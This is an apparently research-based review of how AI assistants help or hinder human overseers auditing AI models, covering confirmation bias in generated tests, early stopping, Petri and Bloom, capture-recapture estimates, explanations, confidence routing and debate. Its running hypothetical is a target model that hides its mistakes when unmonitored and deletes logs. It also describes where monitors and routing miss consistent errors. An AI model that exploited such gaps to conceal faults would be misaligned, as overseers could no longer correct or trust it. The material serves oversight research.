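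These scores measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. A proposal that experts ranked lower might have turned out to be more valuable, and the human figure of 77% implies that people disagree with the labels in almost a quarter of cases. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, object more generally to treating scientists' ratings of early ideas as a fixed gold standard. Researchers therefore cannot say with much confidence when following the assistant was a mistake, which makes over-reliance difficult to measure in such decisions.

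If the labels are a reasonable guide, deferring could still reduce accuracy considerably. Suppose a researcher takes the assistant's choice in 72% of pairs, as the flip rate in the Anthropic trial would imply, and judges the rest independently with 77% accuracy. The researcher would be right about 65% of the time if the assistant is right 60% of the time, and about 58% of the time if the assistant guesses, compared with 77% when judging every pair alone.

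This calculation probably exaggerates the loss. The analysts in the trial were choosing between options of roughly equal merit, and people might resist a bad suggestion more when one proposal is clearly better. Safety researchers also know a lot about the weaknesses of language models, but that knowledge may not help them notice when a suggestion has influenced them. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to solve problems from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

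Hypotheses about a target model are at least easier to test than research proposals. If the assistant proposes that a model behaves worse when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, an experiment can show within hours whether it does. An overseer can therefore recover from a bad first hypothesis if the audit has time left to test others. The danger is greatest when the first hypothesis is partly right, because testing it produces real findings and nobody then has a reason to keep looking.

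Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view first. KIberblick advises people to record which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones they examined themselves. In an audit, a later reader could at least use this record to see whether anybody had considered a sixth hypothesis. The trial did not test any of these measures, and the analyst who wrote a plan before consulting the agent still abandoned two parts of it.

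## When the assistant proposes the test cases

Once the overseer has accepted some hypotheses, the assistant can write a hundred test cases for them in minutes. This saves a lot of work, but the tests tend to stay close to the hypotheses that prompted them, and having so many of them can make the coverage look thorough. When one test exposes a fault, the overseer may feel the search has succeeded and stop looking for other faults.

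Suppose the assistant in the hidden-fault audit suspects that the target model hides its mistakes when nobody is monitoring it. It writes 20 tests in which a task goes wrong and nothing suggests monitoring, and the model hides the mistake every time. These results don't support the suspicion as strongly as they seem to, because a model that hid its mistakes whether or not it was monitored would produce the same 20 results. Only a test with monitoring could distinguish the two, and an assistant looking for hidden mistakes has little reason to write one.

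The evidence on this comes mainly from laboratory puzzles, radiology and code review, with a little from people who tested language models.

### Tests that fit the hypothesis

People who look for an effect only where their hypothesis predicts it are using what psychologists call a *positive test strategy*. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic demonstration, a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one followed the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, hear "yes", and become more confident in a rule that was too narrow.

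Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 eventually got it right. Those six had proposed about 1.8 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it. The others had proposed only about one contradicting triple for every four that fitted.

Positive testing is often sensible, as Klayman and Ha argued in 1987. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains Klayman and Ha's reasoning that when the thing you are looking for is rare, looking where you expect it is an efficient way to learn about it. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, because then every positive test comes out as predicted. Serious misconduct is probably rare in most target models, so an assistant has good reason to test where it expects trouble. But a hypothesis drawn from a handful of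 transcripts may well be too narrow.

Batista and Griffiths also tested what happens when an AI supplies the examples. They gave 557 online participants the same 2-4-6 puzzle with a different rule (all three numbers must be even). In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The table leaves out a fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be agreeable.

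| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions did about as much harm as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, so the random sequences seem to have helped mostly because they had nothing to do with the guess.

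Batista and Griffiths prove that examples chosen to fit a guess can mislead even a perfectly logical person who takes them for a fair sample. In the monitoring example, suppose a quarter of failed tasks are unmonitored, and the overseer thinks the target model is equally likely to hide mistakes only when unmonitored or to hide them always. In a fair sample of hidden mistakes, three unmonitored cases in a row would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis, and the overseer's confidence in it should rise from 50% to 98%. But if the assistant picked unmonitored tasks on purpose, the three cases don't favor either hypothesis, and the overseer's confidence should stay at 50%.

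Most people finished the experiment in about five minutes, and they could not request their own tests, as an overseer usually can. The random sequences all followed the true rule, but an auditor cannot draw a random sample of faults that nobody has found yet. The nearest practical equivalent is probably to run the target model on ordinary tasks that nobody chose with the hypothesis in mind.

Language models also favour positive tests when they run the whole search themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models play a version of Wason's game, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their guess than contradicted it, and their rates of finding the rule ranged from 6% to 73% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and current models may do considerably better.

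A simple change of prompt can help, at least for models. Prompts that asked the six reasoning models to consider opposites or counterexamples raised their average success from 42% to 56%. The same prompts did not reliably help the five models without reasoning, and one prompt, which asked for a rule and its complement, lowered their average from about 19% to 13%. An overseer could still reasonably ask an assistant which result would refute its hypothesis, and then ask for tests that could produce that result.

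### Stopping after the first fault

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss another. This is called *satisfaction of search*, after the idea, first proposed in the 1960s, that they feel satisfied and stop looking. Satisfaction of search may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021).

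In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a task called "Ghosts in the Forest". Sixty people without radiology training and 18 radiologists looked for semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and jungles. Each picture contained up to two faces, some obvious and some faint. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 50.0% of those that shared a picture with an obvious one. For the untrained group, the figures were 58.3% and 48.1%. The faint faces were identical in both conditions, so the obvious face must have caused the extra misses.

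This happened partly because people stopped searching early. When untrained participants missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious face and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. People who generally searched longer after a first find tended to show a smaller effect (a correlation of −0.32).

Older evidence on early stopping is mixed. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists missed more abnormalities after finding one, even though they searched for just as long. In another study, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. The first find may use up attention or prime people to look for more of the same. If either happens in audits, a minimum reading time would not solve the problem.

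Audit tools may strengthen the effect, because they usually list the most obvious failure first. Stopping at that failure is fine if the audit is only meant to establish whether the model has a fault. But if the developer then repairs that fault and releases the model, the other faults remain in the released version.

In one study that Adamo and colleagues review, computer marks on images did not reduce these errors. Errors did fall when experimenters removed the first target from the display after someone found it. An audit team could try something similar by setting aside every transcript that shows the known fault and starting a new search of the rest, though the effect in audits is unknown.

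### People and models testing together: AdaTest and AdaTest++

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, an early system built at Microsoft Research that uses one language model to help test another. The user starts with a few tests on one topic, such as neutral sentences about immigration that a classifier should not label as negative. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which typically writes 25 to 150 new ones. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how badly the target fails. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into subtopics, and AdaTest uses those to build the next prompt.

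Each round therefore moves towards inputs that the target model handles worse. One user began with "This is not good", which the classifier correctly gave no chance of being positive. A few suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier wrongly rated 94% likely to be positive.

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an earlier testing tool. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote tests themselves. The second group always used AdaTest last, so practice may explain some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

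Some of these results suggest that generated tests can widen a search rather than narrow it, especially when people run out of ideas. A bilingual tester looking for gender errors in translations wrote sentences by hand with 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family members and professions. With AdaTest, the same person found errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. A software team that had already tested its model thoroughly also found failures in topics it had not thought of.

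Failures per minute is a poor measure of coverage because a tester could score well by finding many examples of one weakness, even though Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates before counting. The researchers also chose the topics in the controlled studies, so the results don't show how well people would have chosen for themselves.

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended AdaTest with a box for requesting tests in plain language and a visual map of the topics covered so far. Six practitioners at a technology company each used the new version, AdaTest++, for 30 minutes. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering system that ran on GPT-3. The assistant generated 80% of the failing tests in the first task and 64% in the second.

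The three who tested the question-answering system had no list of topics and began by exploring freely. One noticed a children's maths textbook nearby and tried some simple sums. The other three received 13 ready-made topics and did no open exploration; they picked topics from the list and looked for failures there. They also tested a different model on a different task, so the list may not fully explain the difference in behaviour, but this difference is what one would expect if a list of suggestions replaces a person's own search.

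Participants also tended to collect evidence for what they already suspected. One asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons but did not look for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which could have shown whether merely mentioning the group caused the errors. Two who were looking for arithmetic failures ignored the sums the system got right. A tester who saves only failures may have 20 wrong sums without knowing whether the system fails on half of all sums or one in fifty.

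### Petri, Bloom and the appearance of coverage

AdaTest generated short test inputs, and a person reviewed the results after every round. In current tools, an *auditing agent* runs the investigation itself and chooses its next step based on the target model's replies, much as Prism's agents do.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes what to investigate. An auditor model simulates a realistic setting and holds a long conversation with the target model, inventing users and tools as it goes. A judge model then scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

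Petri's users still decide what it tests. A summary on HackerNoon advises people to devise the hypotheses and realistic scenarios themselves and to use models mainly for variations. It also warns that Petri is no substitute for careful human review. A missing idea therefore does the most damage in the seed instructions, because an auditor model can vary a scenario about deception a thousand times without ever testing how the target model handles files.

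Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a more targeted tool. A researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Its results correlate strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separate ordinary models from ones that developers deliberately made to misbehave. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a fault somebody has already named, but it was not built to discover new ones. Anthropic presents it as a complement to Petri, which explores more broadly.

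The announcement of *Petri* argues that testers who can check only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. This is a strong argument for automation, since people who build every test by hand will cover even less. But running more tests does not guarantee good coverage. Anthropic's own evaluations, for example, missed some incidents.

A large number of tests is most misleading when many of them are variations on one idea. If 100 independent tests reveal no fault, an overseer can be 95% confident that the fault rate in situations like those is below about 3%. Suppose instead that the tests come in five groups of 20, one for each hypothesis, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, or 10.5. The 100 tests are worth only about 9.5 independent ones, and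 the upper limit on the fault rate rises from about 3% to about 27%.

Even that limit applies only to the kinds of situation the assistant wrote. A fault that appears only in very long tasks would not show up in any number of short ones. Anthropic's automated audit runs only about two sessions per scenario, so it has less repetition than the example, but a reader would still need to know how much the scenarios differ from each other.

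### Whether people keep searching for themselves

People who start from an AI's findings seem to search less on their own, but they do not stop altogether. The best evidence is a code review experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. It bears on audits only indirectly, although reading a program for faults is fairly similar to reading transcripts for them.

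The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developer worked without help. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, which named 42% of the planted faults on average. In the rest, the developer started from a supposedly automatic review that named all of them.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as those who worked unaided. If they had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of what it missed, they would have reached about 71%. On these figures, they caught about one in seven of the faults it missed. The shortfall is large, though the calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

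Unaided developers reported 7.7 problems per review, including ones the researchers had not planted. Those given ChatGPT's review reported 11.8, but 7.1 of these came from ChatGPT, so they added only 4.7 of their own. Some drop is natural, since ChatGPT had already listed problems they might otherwise have found. Developers who started from the complete list added 5.6 of their own, which shows that they kept looking even with an excellent list.

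The lists also drew developers to the same parts of the code. Across all reviews, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review, although individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in both groups. If audits work the same way, giving several overseers the same set of tests would lose part of the benefit of having more than one.

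ChatGPT's review did not save the developers time or make them more confident, so a manager tracking only time and confidence would not have noticed the change in how they searched. The version they used ran on GPT-4, and a current model would probably identify more of the faults. That would improve the final reviews but might also give people less reason to look further.

We have very little evidence on whether generated tests affect which faults auditors of AI models find on their own. The AdaTest experiments compared testers with and without an assistant, but they didn't separately count the failures that people thought of themselves. The AdaTest++ study had six participants and no unassisted group. Neither study ran a direct test, which would use a target model with several known faults, give generated tests to a random half of the auditors, and count the faults that each auditor found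 outside those tests.

### Estimating how many faults remain

An audit team can estimate how much it has missed by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If few are, the lake must contain many fish they have not caught.

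For faults, the formula is:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Here n₁ is the number of faults the overseer finds, n₂ is the number the assistant finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the overseer finds 20 faults, the assistant finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The overseer has found 12 of the assistant's 30 faults, or 40%. If the overseer also finds 40% of all faults, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. Together they have found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, so there are about 12 faults that neither has found.

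Now suppose the overseer reads the assistant's list first and, like the developers in the code review experiment, searches mostly in the areas it covers. The overseer again reports 20 faults, but 18 of them are on the assistant's list. The estimate falls to 20 × 30 / 18, or about 33, and the two lists together contain 32, so the audit looks almost complete, with about one fault left to find. If the target model really has 50 faults, 18 remain unseen, six more than before.

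The second estimate also looks more precise. With 12 shared faults, the usual margin of error is about 14 in either direction, so a reader has reason to treat the figure of 50 with caution. With 18 shared faults, the margin falls to about 3. A reader can't tell from the numbers that the overseer had seen the list, so anyone who uses this formula needs a record of who read what, and when.

Other departures from independence also bias the estimate. It is too low when some faults are hard for both the overseer and the assistant to find, and too high when the overseer deliberately avoids areas the assistant has covered.

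The team must also decide when two reports describe the same fault. The assistant might report that the target model flatters users, while the overseer reports that it agrees with false claims. If a lenient reader counts three such pairs as matches, the number of shared faults rises from 12 to 15. The estimated total then falls from 50 to 40, and the estimated number of unseen faults falls from 12 to 5, although nobody has found anything new.

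## Which kinds of assistance help overseers judge

After the tests have run, a person has to decide what the transcripts show, and the audit team can choose how much of the assistant's work that person sees. Suppose the target model in the hidden-fault audit makes a mistake and then deletes a log file. The assistant could give only its verdict ("fault"), or add an explanation of why the deletion looks like concealment. It could instead show only the raw evidence, such as the deletion command and the model's instructions about log files. Or it could present the arguments for both concealment and routine tidying.

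Researchers have tested all four kinds of assistance on people, but not in this kind of audit. In the closest experiment, participants checked sentences written by a chatbot. Most of the others used exam questions, medical cases or factual claims.

### Why explanations often fail

Experiments have often found that explanations don't help overseers catch wrong verdicts, even though a gap in the reasoning should be easier to see than a bare mistake. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right, and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found the same for language models. In the 2025 study, people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

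In a 2023 trial published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI model is faulty. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these parts could be irrelevant to the disease, such as bone, but clinicians still had to realise that a lung diagnosis should not depend on them. Biased predictions alone lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. With explanations, they lowered it by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance.

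Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People appear to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. An overseer can quickly check an explanation that points to the line where the target model deleted the log file, but would have to read the whole transcript to check one that describes "a pattern of concealment", and many will accept the assistant's conclusion instead.

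Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, using five groups of 25 people each. The participants had finished high school and judged a language model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could have solved these questions alone, and the model answered half of them incorrectly.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
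|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.57 with the full reasoning, 0.54 with the two-sided arguments and 0.16 with the answer alone. So the two-sided arguments were no better than the full reasoning at helping people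 tell the answers apart, but they made people more suspicious. An audit team might want that extra suspicion if missing a fault is much worse than a needless second look. Most of these percentages are based on about 100 judgments, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

Participants called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 56.5%, but the one-sided argument led them to accept more wrong answers than any other display did. Asking overseers which display they find most useful may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

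In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch. They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. The most popular format set out a plan before carrying it out, but people found the planted error in only 57% of the faulty examples in that format, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms with the popular format (19.2% against 7.7%), though with so few participants that difference probably amounts to about three readings. The difference in finding errors is too large to dismiss this way, but the planted errors may have been easier to spot in the plainer format.

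### Evidence without a verdict

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues is the most relevant to audits, because participants judged real AI output. The researchers asked people whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had supplied the reference answer for each sentence.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

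The main comparison uses the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of these, so its help might easily have done more harm than good. Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated these sentences, along with others on which the AI was somewhat more confident. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, from the search results alone to the full output, including its verdict and confidence. The tenth saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

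Only one of the nine kinds of assistance significantly improved accuracy. People who saw selected quotations and the search results, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
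| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% figure follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the verdicts and reasoning gained the most when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Sensitivity rose from 0.85 without assistance to about 1.18 with the quotations, but only to 0.95 with the verdicts and reasoning added. The verdicts mainly made people agree with the AI more often.

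The quotations may have done no harm when the AI was wrong because, if it had found the right passage but misread it, a rater who saw the passage could still read it correctly. In the hidden-fault audit, this would mean showing the overseer the deletion command and the relevant instructions without the word "fault". But the AI also has to judge which passages to show. The researchers' software guaranteed that each quotation was genuine, not that the AI had picked the right ones. If an assistant leaves out the instruction that told the target model to clear old logs, the remaining evidence will mislead even a careful overseer.

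Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. Everyone who received assistance read that it could mislead them, and some groups also saw that the AI's confidence was low. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with the low confidence figure still did significantly worse than the unaided group. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't help much either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, so trying harder evidently helped them. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher pay reduced over-reliance in a maze task, perhaps because a maze takes less work to check than a factual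 claim.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues also tested *confidence-based routing*, which accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. With the cutoff at 62%, people rated the 280 least certain sentences, about 15% of the 1,918 in total. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. On the 280, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters saw the search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

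Routing worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its mistakes. These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, with 111 among the 280 sentences that went to people and 125 among the 1,638 that nobody checked. The most successful version of routing left about 168 errors, roughly three-quarters of them in the unchecked sentences.

Routing sends the overseer only the cases in which the AI assistant is uncertain, so it offers no protection against a mistake the assistant makes consistently. This would be a serious weakness in a safety audit. A judge model could classify a polite evasion as harmless in all 50 runs, and because the runs agreed, the overseer would not see the transcript.

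The same results suggest that showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning is best only within a narrow range of AI accuracy. If the accuracy rates in the table stayed the same as the AI improved, evidence alone would be best until the AI was right about 74% of the time. From about 76%, accepting its verdict without any human check would give the highest accuracy. These cutoffs are rough because the rates would surely change on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues similarly found that where the AI was more confident, some other forms of assistance did better than evidence alone, and the AI by itself did better still.

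That comparison gives all mistakes equal weight. If wrongly accepting a verdict is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, showing overseers only the evidence remains the better choice for longer, because people who saw only the evidence caught far more of the AI's errors.

There are two reasons to treat the 91.3% with caution. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which tends to inflate the result. They also opened the final evidence experiment to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of its raters had more practice than the unaided raters whose judgments produced the 89.3%.

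Unaided raters improved with practice, from 75.1% accuracy on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. Routing with these practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence now had almost no benefit. Showing the full output, including the AI's confidence, now lowered accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Professional evaluators are presumably more like the practised raters than the new ones. If so, an assistant that collects evidence may save them time without improving their accuracy, and one that shows its conclusions could make their judgments worse. In an earlier round, though, every form of assistance slowed raters down, partly because they had more to read. An audit team would have to test whether an assistant that collects evidence saves any time.

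### Questioning the assistant and researching its answers

An overseer who doubts a verdict can also question the assistant about it. In an early and encouraging study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see whether questioning the model had helped people answer correctly. On exam questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations might lead to right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues take the opposite pattern as a sign that people often just deferred to the model when they did not know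 the answer.

This is plausible but unproven, because people also talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The number of messages made no difference on a reading-comprehension task in the same study. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that people had learned to cross-examine the model.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on topics that few participants would know: law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They first gave their own estimate and then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on each question.

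Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, a respectable share for people who knew little about the subject. But their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. This under-reliance kept them below 75%, even though they also failed to correct most of the model's errors.

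Before the questioning, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options. This group reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall improvement. They did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and participants who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. Together with Palod and colleagues' results, this suggests that two-sided arguments are useful mainly for making people harder to persuade.

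In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. The rest were mostly accidents or lucky guesses. A more capable assistant would probably contradict itself less often, leaving overseers with fewer clues.

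In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on the same kinds of subjects. For each question, they estimated the answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

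The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. The participants did about 1,700 hours of research, assuming everyone used the suggested time, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, and suspect that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. An overseer could do the same after checking that the assistant got the file name, time and command right, and feel surer that the deletion was concealment, though none of those facts shows this.

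The list of questions may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse than people without it, perhaps because they spent time on the unhelpful questions.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They too were right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have lowered the strong researchers' scores and raised the weak ones'. But the ten were not part of the randomised comparison, so the top two may just have been unusually good.

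Finding evidence helped in the Google DeepMind study but not in this one, perhaps because the freelancers had already read GPT-4's verdict and reasoning when they began their research. The most successful raters at Google DeepMind never saw a verdict. The tasks also differed a great deal, so the results may differ for another reason. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and offer little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

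### Critiques written by models

Another approach is to have the assistant look only for faults. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. This was an early demonstration that a model could help people judge the output of a similar model.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT alone. It also faced a trade-off, because a critic that lists more real bugs also tends to invent more. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer invented ones. They therefore mainly prevented commission errors, and would probably have missed any bug that CriticGPT missed.

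A critique can also narrow what people think about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of a single paper can't establish that the critique caused the closer agreement, and the 2026 paper treats anchoring as a design problem for future work. But if the critique did cause it, overseers who read the same critique could appear to have reached the same judgment independently, like analysts who follow the same AI agent.

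### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed overseeing AI through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments would tend to win even when the judge knew less than the debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Debate did better than *consultancy* when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which in most setups is wrong half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds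 that people made many of their mistakes under consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up such evidence.

Two recent studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Debate also made people better at telling when they were likely to be right.

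How a single adviser compares with a debate depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. By Rahman and colleagues' counts, people were right in about 84% of sessions in which the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If both rates stayed the same, people would do as well with a single adviser as with a debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Always accepting the adviser's answer would then also give 70%. Most audit teams would hope for an assistant that is right much more often.

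Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant judged one claim, read a debate about it and judged it again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement, while a single adviser who was wrong half of the time made no significant difference. Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic.

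Debate can correct false beliefs, but the people who read these debates ended up only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. About 90 people took part in this condition, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Carro and colleagues also used five commercial AI models as judges, and these answered 85% to 93% of the same kinds of questions correctly before reading any debate. Someone who accepted one of these models' answers would have done far better than the people who read the debates.

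Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for questions where people have reason not to trust a model's own answer, such as whether that model is hiding a fault. A model's accuracy on scientific topics is weak evidence of its honesty on that question. The defence is fair, but neither experiment tests it, because the debaters had no stake in the answer and argued whichever side the researchers assigned.

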